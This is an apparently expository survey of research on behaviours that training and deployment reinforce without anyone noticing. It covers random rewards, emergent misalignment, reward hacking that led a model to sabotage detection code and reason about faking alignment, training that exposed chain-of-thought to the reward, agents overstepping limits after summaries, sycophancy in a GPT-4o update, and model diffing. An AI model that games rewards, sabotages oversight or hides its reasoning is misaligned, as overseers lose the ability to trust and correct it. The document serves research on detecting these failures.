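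Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without training. When they rewarded any output containing the word "python", the model used code in more than 99% of answers within 20 steps, and its score rose. When they withheld the format reward from answers with code, that reward no longer improved performance. Under the same restriction, the reward for incorrect answers still improved it, so code was not the whole explanation.

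The same random and incorrect rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Forcing Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to begin its answers with Python cut its score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the maths model, already used code in 92.2% of its answers but did better without it. When training improved this model's accuracy, it did so mostly by moving the model away from code.

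### Why a random reward might favour old habits

When the reward is a coin toss, the expected policy gradient is zero, because every output is equally likely to earn it. Shao and colleagues, in the February 2026 revision of their paper, attribute the gains to clipping, a feature of GRPO. GRPO can use one batch of outputs for several updates, and clipping stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has risen by a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, a token can rise from 80% to 96%, or from 1% to 1.2%, so tokens the model already prefers have much more room to rise. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy could rise or fall depending on the random seed.

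Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found some support for this account by comparing algorithms. When they trained a Qwen model with random rewards, two methods that follow the true policy gradient more closely than GRPO left its maths performance flat, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards the choice that was initially more likely, but a plain policy gradient did not.

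Chen and colleagues dispute the explanation. They calculate that clipping provides too little signal to improve performance directly, and argue that it mainly makes a model's outputs less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They suggest instead that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so the reward does less damage.

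A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that these rewards activate memorized answers. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the weak and spurious rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Memorization therefore probably explains part of the large gains on MATH-500.

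It can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, on the same outputs with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after the model had begun training on more selective data. When the earlier checkpoint had written the outputs, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. Since the outputs and rewards were the same for both checkpoints, the difference in their gains came from something about their starting weights.

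The training was more erratic than the averages show. In the condition with a 4.5-point average gain, the best of 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80.0%. Without that run, the average gain would have been about 0.4 points. Random rewards can therefore bring out a useful ability, but not reliably.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled, because the studies differ in models, prompts and clipping. In practice, training can strengthen a habit even when a reward audit finds that the habit earns no extra reward. A training run with random rewards from the same checkpoint helps to detect this. If the habit grows there too, the content of the reward is not needed to explain it. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a routine control.

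### Harmful behaviour outside the trained task

The goblins spread from one personality to another, but they were only a verbal habit. Emergent misalignment is a much broader change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant gave users code with security flaws without warning them. They asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost none.

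In a control experiment, the user explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. Training on these examples produced almost no misalignment, even though the assistant's code was the same, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the result. A plausible interpretation is that the original examples taught the model to act like an assistant willing to harm its users, while the control examples gave it a harmless reason to write the same code.

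Researchers deliberately chose those examples to be bad. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward hacking in Anthropic's own coding environments could have a similar effect. They used synthetic documents or a prompt to give a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The training did not reward harming anyone outside those tasks.

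Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its responses. Later safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was gone.

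Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, though the model still cheated. As in the security-class control, only the apparent meaning of the behaviour changed. This suggests that what a model learns from a rewarded action depends partly on the premise it acted under. The rates don't measure how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers taught the model about cheating and chose tasks that were vulnerable to it.

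### Rewarding the chain of thought by accident

Developers can try to catch such changes by reading a model's reasoning during training, but this works less well if the reward also depends on the reasoning, because a model can score higher by leaving out incriminating thoughts. In an alignment risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and maths environments.

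The safety research organization Redwood Research criticized Anthropic for letting this happen more than once, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

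Redwood Research argues that a simple check would probably have found the larger error, which affected 8% of episodes. Someone who inspected the exact input to the reward for 100 random episodes would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92^100) of missing it. The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood Research also suggests an automated test that changes the chain of thought, keeps the rest of the episode fixed, and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

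How much harm the exposure did, if any, depends on how Anthropic scored those episodes. If the reward checked only whether a spreadsheet contained the right total, the model's reasoning could not have affected the score. But a model used as a grader may mark an output down for stating an intention to cheat, even if the grader's instructions mention only the task. Redwood Research itself guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. It suspects that training on final answers also affects the reasoning, because the model does not sharply separate the two.

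It also acknowledges that Anthropic reported the problem openly and relied little on the chain of thought when arguing that the model was safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls the model the company's best-aligned so far by "essentially all available measures". If any of those measures used the model's written reasoning, a good score could partly reflect what the model had learned to leave out of it.

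Training that makes a model less likely to disclose a forbidden premise weakens the absence of a disclosure as evidence much more than it weakens a disclosure. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model relied on such a premise, and that a model that did would disclose it 60% of the time. Finding no disclosure lowers the probability to about 4%. If training has cut the disclosure rate to 20%, the same finding lowers it only to about 8%. A disclosure remains strong evidence because this kind of training doesn't reward false ones.

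Redwood Research expects such training to affect mainly what a model writes, not how well it can reason without writing. If so, the chain of thought should remain more informative on tasks the model can't solve without it. But if a developer trains its next model on this one's reasoning, the next model may learn to leave out the same things, much as GPT-5.5 could learn about goblins from its fine-tuning data.

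### Finding out what data would teach

The reward audit at OpenAI began with a word that people had already noticed. Bhalla and colleagues try to find habits before training, without knowing in advance which ones to look for. They work with preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The model will also learn any incidental difference between them, such as more bold text in the chosen responses.

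The researchers run both responses through a sparse autoencoder and group features that tend to occur together. For each pair, they calculate how much more often the features in a group appear in the chosen response than in the rejected one. They also sort the pairs by subject, ignoring which response was chosen, and compute

Δ = average difference within a subject − average difference in all other pairs.

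A large positive Δ suggests that the data will teach the model to express those features on that subject. The researchers subtract the average for other subjects because chosen responses may be longer and activate more features of every kind. They keep only results that have the same direction in both halves of the data. In another version of the method, they start with a type of prompt and look for what distinguishes the chosen responses to it.

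They tested these predictions on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, by training Llama-3.1-8B on it and comparing the model's outputs before and after DPO. Predictions from the subject-based method accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular types of prompt accounted for 58%, perhaps because many of these types made up only about 0.1% of the data. The 90% figure is impressive but somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, since the researchers used the same autoencoder to make the predictions and measure the outcome, on prompts from the same dataset.

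The researchers also ran tests that did not depend on the autoencoder. The method had found examples in Dolci that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and standard safety benchmarks confirmed that it refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. The method had also found examples that encouraged the model to flatter users about their speculative physics, recognise benchmark questions, and include links in answers on sensitive topics. All of these behaviours increased after training, and nearly all the links the researchers inspected were invented.

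### Removing a habit from the training signal

Bhalla and colleagues also planted habits in training data to see whether they could stop a model from learning them. In one experiment, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts to mention goblins and added preference pairs that favoured goblins for 5% of the DPO prompts. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its outputs on ordinary benchmarks.

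They tried four remedies. They removed the relevant training text, told the model in the prompt to show the habit, steered its activations towards the habit during training, or subtracted a penalty from the reward. The prompt and the steering work by giving the model a temporary reason for the habit, so that training has less need to build it into the weights. The penalty changes the reward from r to

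r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly the output shows the habit and λ sets the size of the penalty. All four reduced the planted habits, but removing individual words worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence.

Habits in the original data were harder to isolate than planted ones. Trying to prevent one formatting habit, such as bold text, often reduced others too, including tables and emojis. Penalizing unsafe compliance in the reward worked fairly consistently across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Explaining the habit in the prompt did not work reliably there, although it had worked on the planted habits.

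The best remedy reduced all four habits tied to particular types of prompt on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented links. The model was already highly sycophantic before DPO, and the dataset contained few clear examples of sycophancy outside physics. After the researchers removed examples of questionable fan fiction from the DPO data, DPO still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They found many more such examples in the earlier fine-tuning data. Cleaning one dataset might likewise fail to remove the loan assistant's preference for minority religions if an earlier stage of training had already taught it.

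## How use reinforces behaviour after release

Although a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during use, the system around it may store conversations, save memories and look up documents, and ordinary use can change all of these. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe the behaviour of an agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps, as

e ~ π_θ(· | τ, C).

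The probabilities of an agent's actions depend on its weights, task and context. Use can "train" the system as a whole even while the weights stay fixed, because it changes the context, and what the agent does in one context can become part of the next. Use changes the weights only if the developer later trains on data from users.

To find the source of a change, a tester can give the loan assistant the same application with an empty context, then add the conversation, the saved memories and the retrieved documents one at a time. If a preference for one religion appears only when the memories are added, the memories are the source. If it appears with an empty context but not in an earlier checkpoint, the weights have changed.

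| Channel | What persists | What can undo it | Which log would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Text in the context, until the conversation ends | Starting a new conversation | The full transcript, with system prompts and summaries |
| Saved memory | Past cases, rules and preferences, across conversations | Deleting the entries and whatever the agent derived from them | The entries behind each decision, and the origin of each entry |
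| Retrieved sources | Changes to the sources or the search system | Restoring the earlier sources or search settings | Search queries and the exact text retrieved, with dates |
| User feedback | Changed weights, once the developer trains on it | Returning to an earlier checkpoint, or retraining | Training data and the score from each reward |

### Conversations that reverse a truth probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions with each possible answer, and trained a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones. They then measured how well the probe separated them at different points in a conversation:

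margin = sum over questions of [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)],

where φ is the probe's score. If a true answer scores 3 and a false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores swap, it subtracts 5.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" turned the margin negative. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data and tested it on two longer conversations. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god.

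The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions related to each conversation. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The researchers had replayed existing scripts for both conversations as if Gemma had written them, but a conversation that Gemma did take part in had a similar effect. Science fiction stories changed the margin much less. When a script made the model argue both sides of the consciousness question, the probe's readings shifted back and forth as the model changed roles.

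Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-playing rather than a lasting change of belief, and the swings support this interpretation. Either way, a probe trained on short prompts can give the wrong reading in a long conversation, even though the model's weights haven't changed. How often this happens in ordinary use is unclear, because the researchers tested only a few conversations and chose some of them for their dramatic content.

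Less dramatic context can also change a model's answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them a task, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate on moral and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases. The researchers picked questions on which models often disagree, so the rate would probably be lower for more settled questions. Reading political texts shifted Grok 4's position in 27.2% of cases.

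When GPT-5 did its own web research on political topics, its stated position shifted in 1.7% of cases, while its choice of action in related tasks shifted in 9.9%. Some of these shifts may be ordinary variation between runs, but a tester who asked only for GPT-5's opinion could have missed a change in what it did.

### Agents that continue someone else's drift

Agents can drift from the goal in their instructions during long tasks, when much of their context consists of their own earlier actions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this goal drift over more than 100,000 tokens and linked it partly to agents' growing tendency to continue patterns in their context.

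Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each model managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. At each step, they calculated

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − M)/T,

where G is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and T is the total budget. An agent with 80% in the first kind and 20% in the second has a drift of 0.2.

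Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed zero or near-zero drift from its goal. The researchers then had other models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. In a longer test where the goal changed partway through, many models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones.

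This is good evidence that a model can pick up drift from a transcript, but weaker evidence that current models drift by themselves. Unclear instructions also explain some of the failures. GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the model already held.

Pressure during a run seems to affect an agent's behaviour more than the run's length does. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke more of the rules in their system prompts when comments in their environment appealed to a competing value such as security, while the number of steps had a less consistent effect.

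Drift can also recur on the same tasks. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times to see whether agents exceeded their authorization. Tasks that produced drift at least once produced it in 83% to 86% of their runs on average. If every task had the same 10% chance of drift on each run, that figure would be about 29%. Unless drift is common on nearly every task, it must be concentrated in particular ones, and a tester can look for what those tasks have in common.

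### Summaries that drop the limits

When a context gets too long, many agents replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. This could remove text that causes an agent's behaviour to drift, but it can also remove instructions that would have prevented drift. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries in real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

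*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested what happens when compaction drops a limit on what an agent may do. In one scenario, an agent had to restore a company's software to an earlier version, but only after a manager approved. The summary kept the goal and how to achieve it but left out the need for approval. Across the experiments, agents never overstepped their limits when the summary preserved them, but did so in up to 87% of cases when it omitted them. The omission, rather than compaction itself, was therefore the problem. A log that keeps only the latest summary would not show the cause, because the missing instruction appears only in the original text.

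*ContextEcho* (2026) found that models' helpful-assistant persona changed during a long coding session and often stayed changed after compaction. Adding a single example exchange in the original style restored it. However, the main comparison used only one session. The added exchange also made models more compliant in general, so it may have hidden the change without removing its cause.

### An agent that imitates its own past cases

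What an agent saves to memory remains available in new conversations. Suppose the loan assistant saves every finished assessment and retrieves the four most similar ones when a new application arrives. If the assistant once approved an applicant because of his religion, it may retrieve that case for a similar applicant, imitate the decision and save the result. It can then retrieve two such precedents for the next similar applicant.

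*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this loop with three agents. One answered questions about health records, another planned a car's path, and the third classified network attacks. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini with fixed weights. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples and handled between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, a pattern the researchers call experience-following.

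The effect on performance depended on what the agent saved. The table gives the percentage of tasks it completed correctly.

| Cases added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

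To isolate the effect of stored mistakes, the researchers reran the driving task with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. The agent did better, and the gap widened over time when the original memory contained every case or those that a language model had approved. This is fairly strong evidence that mistakes in memory led to new mistakes. The last row of the table is optimistic for real deployments, where the right answer is often unknown when the agent saves a case.

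In a simple model, filtering can stop a mistake from spreading. If the agent retrieves each stored mistake for three later cases and copies it in half of them, one mistake produces 1.5 new ones on average. Those produce 2.25 more, and so on. If a filter rejects 40% of the copies, each mistake produces only 0.9 new ones on average, and the error gradually dies out. Real agents are more complicated, since they retrieve several cases at once and may notice a mistake.

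Deleting cases that had led to poor results raised the agent's accuracy on health records from 38.9% to 42.7% when it could check the results against the right answer. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion reduced accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. An unreliable judge can cause good cases to be deleted along with bad ones.

### Safety changes without new weights

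Memory can also make an agent more likely to comply with harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve ordinary programming problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful software. Without the saved strategies, it refused 99.4% of requests and complied successfully with 0.6%. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and complied successfully with 20.6%. Any long text about solving coding problems might have lowered refusals, so a comparison with unrelated coding text would help show how much the content of the strategies mattered.

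In another experiment, seven models received invented histories of customer service, sales, medical and financial cases in which certain actions had earned good feedback. Several leading models then repeated those actions in more than 60% of new cases, even when the actions harmed the user or the company. One medical agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. None of the models behaved this way without the histories.

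Such a habit can start suddenly, as it did in a simulated service agent. Researchers ran the agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds with the same ten queries. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was a single simulation with few test queries, so it shows that an abrupt change is possible but doesn't establish how common such changes are.

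The same study followed models that trained themselves on their own coding tasks, which did change their weights. They gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, and a short round of safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%. The agents with saved memories were easier to correct in principle, because removing the memories restored the earlier behaviour. Keeping the memories but telling the coding agent to treat them only as references helped less, raising refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%.

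### Rules that survive deletion

Many agents save both individual cases and general rules drawn from their experience. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a bad rule may not remove its effects. If the loan assistant learns the rule that members of a congregation always repay, it will approve more of their loans and save those approvals. If someone then deletes the rule, the assistant can learn it again from the saved approvals.

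Wang and colleagues tested whether saving rules does more harm than good by comparing agents that wrote guidance for each task and then discarded it with agents that kept it for later. The agents that discarded their guidance did better in all four comparisons. On simulated household tasks, discarding it rather than keeping it raised the success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% for Llama 4 Scout and from 92.7% to 96.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

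In most of the six settings the researchers examined, rules that an agent wrote after exposure to a harmful rule were more often harmful themselves. This doesn't establish that the saved rules reproduced themselves, because the researchers labelled a rule harmful if tasks that used it succeeded less often, and agents may have used those rules on harder tasks. In a more controlled test on 30 tasks, deliberately wrong rules reduced the success rate only from 23% to 20%, about one task, while useful rules raised it to 40%.

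A saved premise can cause errors even if it is true. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of users' preferences, such as saving money, and then tasks where those preferences should not apply. The preferences worsened the settings the models chose for software tools in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers refined the scenarios to provoke this failure, so these figures do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

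Detecting such effects requires a log of which memories the agent retrieved for each decision. For each rule the agent learned, the log should also record which cases it came from and which earlier rules were in the agent's context when it learned the rule. An auditor could then rerun a decision without one memory to see whether the decision changes, and trace what else that memory influenced. *DriftGuard* (2026) estimates each memory's contribution to a decision while the agent is running, but its tests concern memories planted by attackers. *Springdrift* (2026), an agent system, keeps enough records to reconstruct past decisions, but its developers have reported on only one 23-day deployment.

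### New sources, same model

Many assistants search for documents before answering, and a change in what they find can change their premises. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, describe Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that apparently stopped updating in April 2026. In August, it still presented SpaceX as a private company, although SpaceX had gone public. AI systems continued to cite the site, so an assistant could take the outdated claim as a premise even if its model had not changed.

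The search system can also change. According to figures that Klonick and DiResta cite from the analytics company Promptwatch, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026. The decline began on the day ChatGPT changed how it turned questions into searches, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the change caused it. Citation counts don't show whether the answers changed. To test that, someone would have to give the same model the old and new documents for the same questions, which is possible only if the system saved the documents' text.

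### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

User feedback affects a model's weights only when a developer trains on it, and then it can affect everyone who uses the new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, whose training used user feedback. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

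The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.3 higher on user ratings. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the difference in total reward is

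−0.2(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.5w − 0.2.

Training discourages flattery when the weight w is below 0.4 and encourages it above that. A small change in w can therefore reverse training's effect on flattery, even though each reply's scores on both measures stay the same.

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it while others kept the old version. But such tests partly measure thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also added to training. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty could therefore do well in the test.

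Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", mainly because of its tone and style. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk. The company released the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. It now says this was the wrong decision.

By Sunday, 27 April, two days after the release was complete, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy quickly, without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began replacing the weights with those of the previous version, a process that took about a day.

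OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release and to announce even small updates. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

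The case is good evidence that a change users rate highly can pass a developer's checks and still make a model worse. The evidence that the thumbs-up reward was the cause is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a training run that left out only that reward.

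## Finding what training changed inside a model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests, as a hypothetical example, that comparing GPT-4o's internals before and after its sycophantic update might have revealed the problem that OpenAI's evaluations missed. This kind of comparison, called model diffing, is appealing for finding behaviours that training reinforces unnoticed, because researchers don't have to name the behaviour in advance. They look for whatever changed between two versions, then work out what the change does.

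### Why separately trained SAEs don't match

A sparse autoencoder looks like a natural tool for this, since people can often name its features. An encoder turns an activation a into a longer list of features f, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation â:

f = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Df + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and the feature's value determines how much of that direction to add. Training minimizes

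‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of all feature values).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes most features to zero. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest features.

Training starts from random weights, and this procedure doesn't fix the order of the features. If a bank trained one SAE on its loan assistant in March and another in June, feature 500 might respond to religious affiliation in the first and to postcodes in the second. The bank then couldn't learn anything about religion by comparing the average value of feature 500 in the two SAEs.

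### One SAE for every checkpoint

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided the problem by training a single SAE on all the checkpoints together. They used this method, Fixed-SAE Track, to follow Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, for a total of 13 including the original model.

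They recorded each checkpoint's activation x at the last token of every prompt, in layer 27 of 28. They pooled these activations and standardized them, using the pooled mean μ and scale s:

x̃ = (x − μ)/s.

Then they trained one TopK SAE on the pool, with 12,288 features of which 32 could be active at a time:

z = TopK(Ex̃ + b)

x̂ = Dz + c.

After that they froze the SAE and used it to re-encode the activations from every checkpoint, so that feature 4,974 referred to the same direction at step 0 and at step 600. For each feature f, they averaged its value over N prompts at checkpoint t, and defined its drift as the change from the first checkpoint to the last:

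ā_f(t) = (1/N) · sum over prompts i of z_{i,f}(t)

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0).

Drift is positive when training amplified the feature and negative when training suppressed it. Pooling the checkpoints matters because an SAE trained only on the original model might have no feature for something that appeared later.

Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were concentrated near the output. The largest drift in layer 27 was more than four times the largest in layer 6. Du and colleagues interpreted each feature by looking at the text the model was writing when that feature was most active. The amplified features responded mainly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new reasoning step and the symbols that mark off a formula. The suppressed features responded more to the people, objects and units in the problem, and to connecting phrases.

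Du and colleagues describe the overall change as gradual, but about 86% of the amplification took place in the first 50 steps, between their first two checkpoints, so they could not see how it developed. Catching a habit as it forms would require saving checkpoints much more often at the start.

### A gain that came mostly from formatting

The reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. Du and colleagues therefore measured both strict accuracy, which requires the right answer inside the wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which counts any right answer with or without it. They also measured the tag rate, which is how often the model used the wrapper.

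To test whether the amplified features caused the improvement, they steered the original model at layer 27 along the sum of those features' directions, d_f, with strength α.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Original, steered with α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

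Steering raised strict accuracy about as much as reinforcement learning did, and steering in random directions did not produce the same peak. The published figures are consistent with a test of 120 questions, which would mean the steered model beat the trained one by only two questions. Du and colleagues say that steering recovered about 80% of the gain from training, but these figures put the recovery slightly above 100%.

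Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the tag rate. For the original model, the product is 0.275 × 0.092, or 0.025. Training would have raised this to 0.147 if it had changed only the tag rate, but to just 0.028 if it had changed only lenient accuracy. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from adding the tags the grader looks for. On one word problem, the original model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but scored nothing because it left off the tags. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included them.

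Du and colleagues also tested whether training had produced new solutions. They found 29 school-level problems that a related maths model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled the earlier model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. As with the random rewards that made a Qwen model write more Python, training seems mostly to have made existing abilities easier to bring out. However, the problems were fairly easy, so this result is weak evidence about harder ones.

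Longer training had a larger effect. The first run had levelled off because its learning rate was shrinking on a schedule, so the researchers restarted it with a constant rate for another 2,000 steps. The tag rate reached 0.983, and lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the original model in that experiment. On 120 questions, that accuracy gain would be 13 more right answers, which suggests a real improvement in reasoning but is not conclusive.

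The method measured drift only at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it might miss a premise that enters during the reasoning. The SAE also left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a change could be hidden in that half. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the most amplified features also concerned formatting, but experiments that removed features from those models were inconclusive.

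### Crosscoders

A crosscoder compares two models by describing the activations of both with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate direction in each model:

ĥ_old(x) = sum over j of f_j(x) · d_j,old + c_old

ĥ_new(x) = sum over j of f_j(x) · d_j,new + c_new.

Here f_j(x) is the value of feature j on the text x, which is the same for both models. If a feature helps to describe both models, both of its directions should have a substantial length. If only the new model uses it, the old direction should shrink towards zero. Researchers can therefore sort features by

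R_j = ‖d_j,new‖ / (‖d_j,old‖ + ‖d_j,new‖),

which is about 0.5 for a shared feature and close to 1 for one found only in the new model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed two ways this ratio can make a concept that both models share look new. First, the original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty that grows with the length of both directions. When a concept is weaker in the old model, training the crosscoder can set the concept's old direction to zero to reduce the penalty, even though the old model has the concept. Second, the crosscoder can represent a concept with one feature in the new model and a combination of other features in the old one.

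To detect these errors, the researchers took a feature's direction in the new model and found the multiple β that best fitted the old model's activations:

β_old = the β that minimizes the sum over texts of ‖β · f_j(x) · d_j,new − h_old(x)‖².

They computed β_new the same way from the new model's activations. A ratio β_old/β_new near 0 suggests that the concept really is specific to the new model, while a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it equally.

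They applied this check to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. With the original kind of crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared to exist only in the chatbot, but most failed the check. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps the largest features across a batch of texts instead of using the L1 penalty, largely avoided this problem. The chatbot-only features it found included one that responded when the user stated something false and several that responded to different grounds for refusing a request.

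Minder and colleagues then tested whether the new features affected what the chatbot wrote. They added these features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chatbot's remaining layers, and measured how much the predicted words still differed from the chatbot's own. Among the 3,176 highest-ranked features of the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half removed 50% of the difference near the start of a response, and the bottom half removed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, features ranked high by length did no better than those ranked low.

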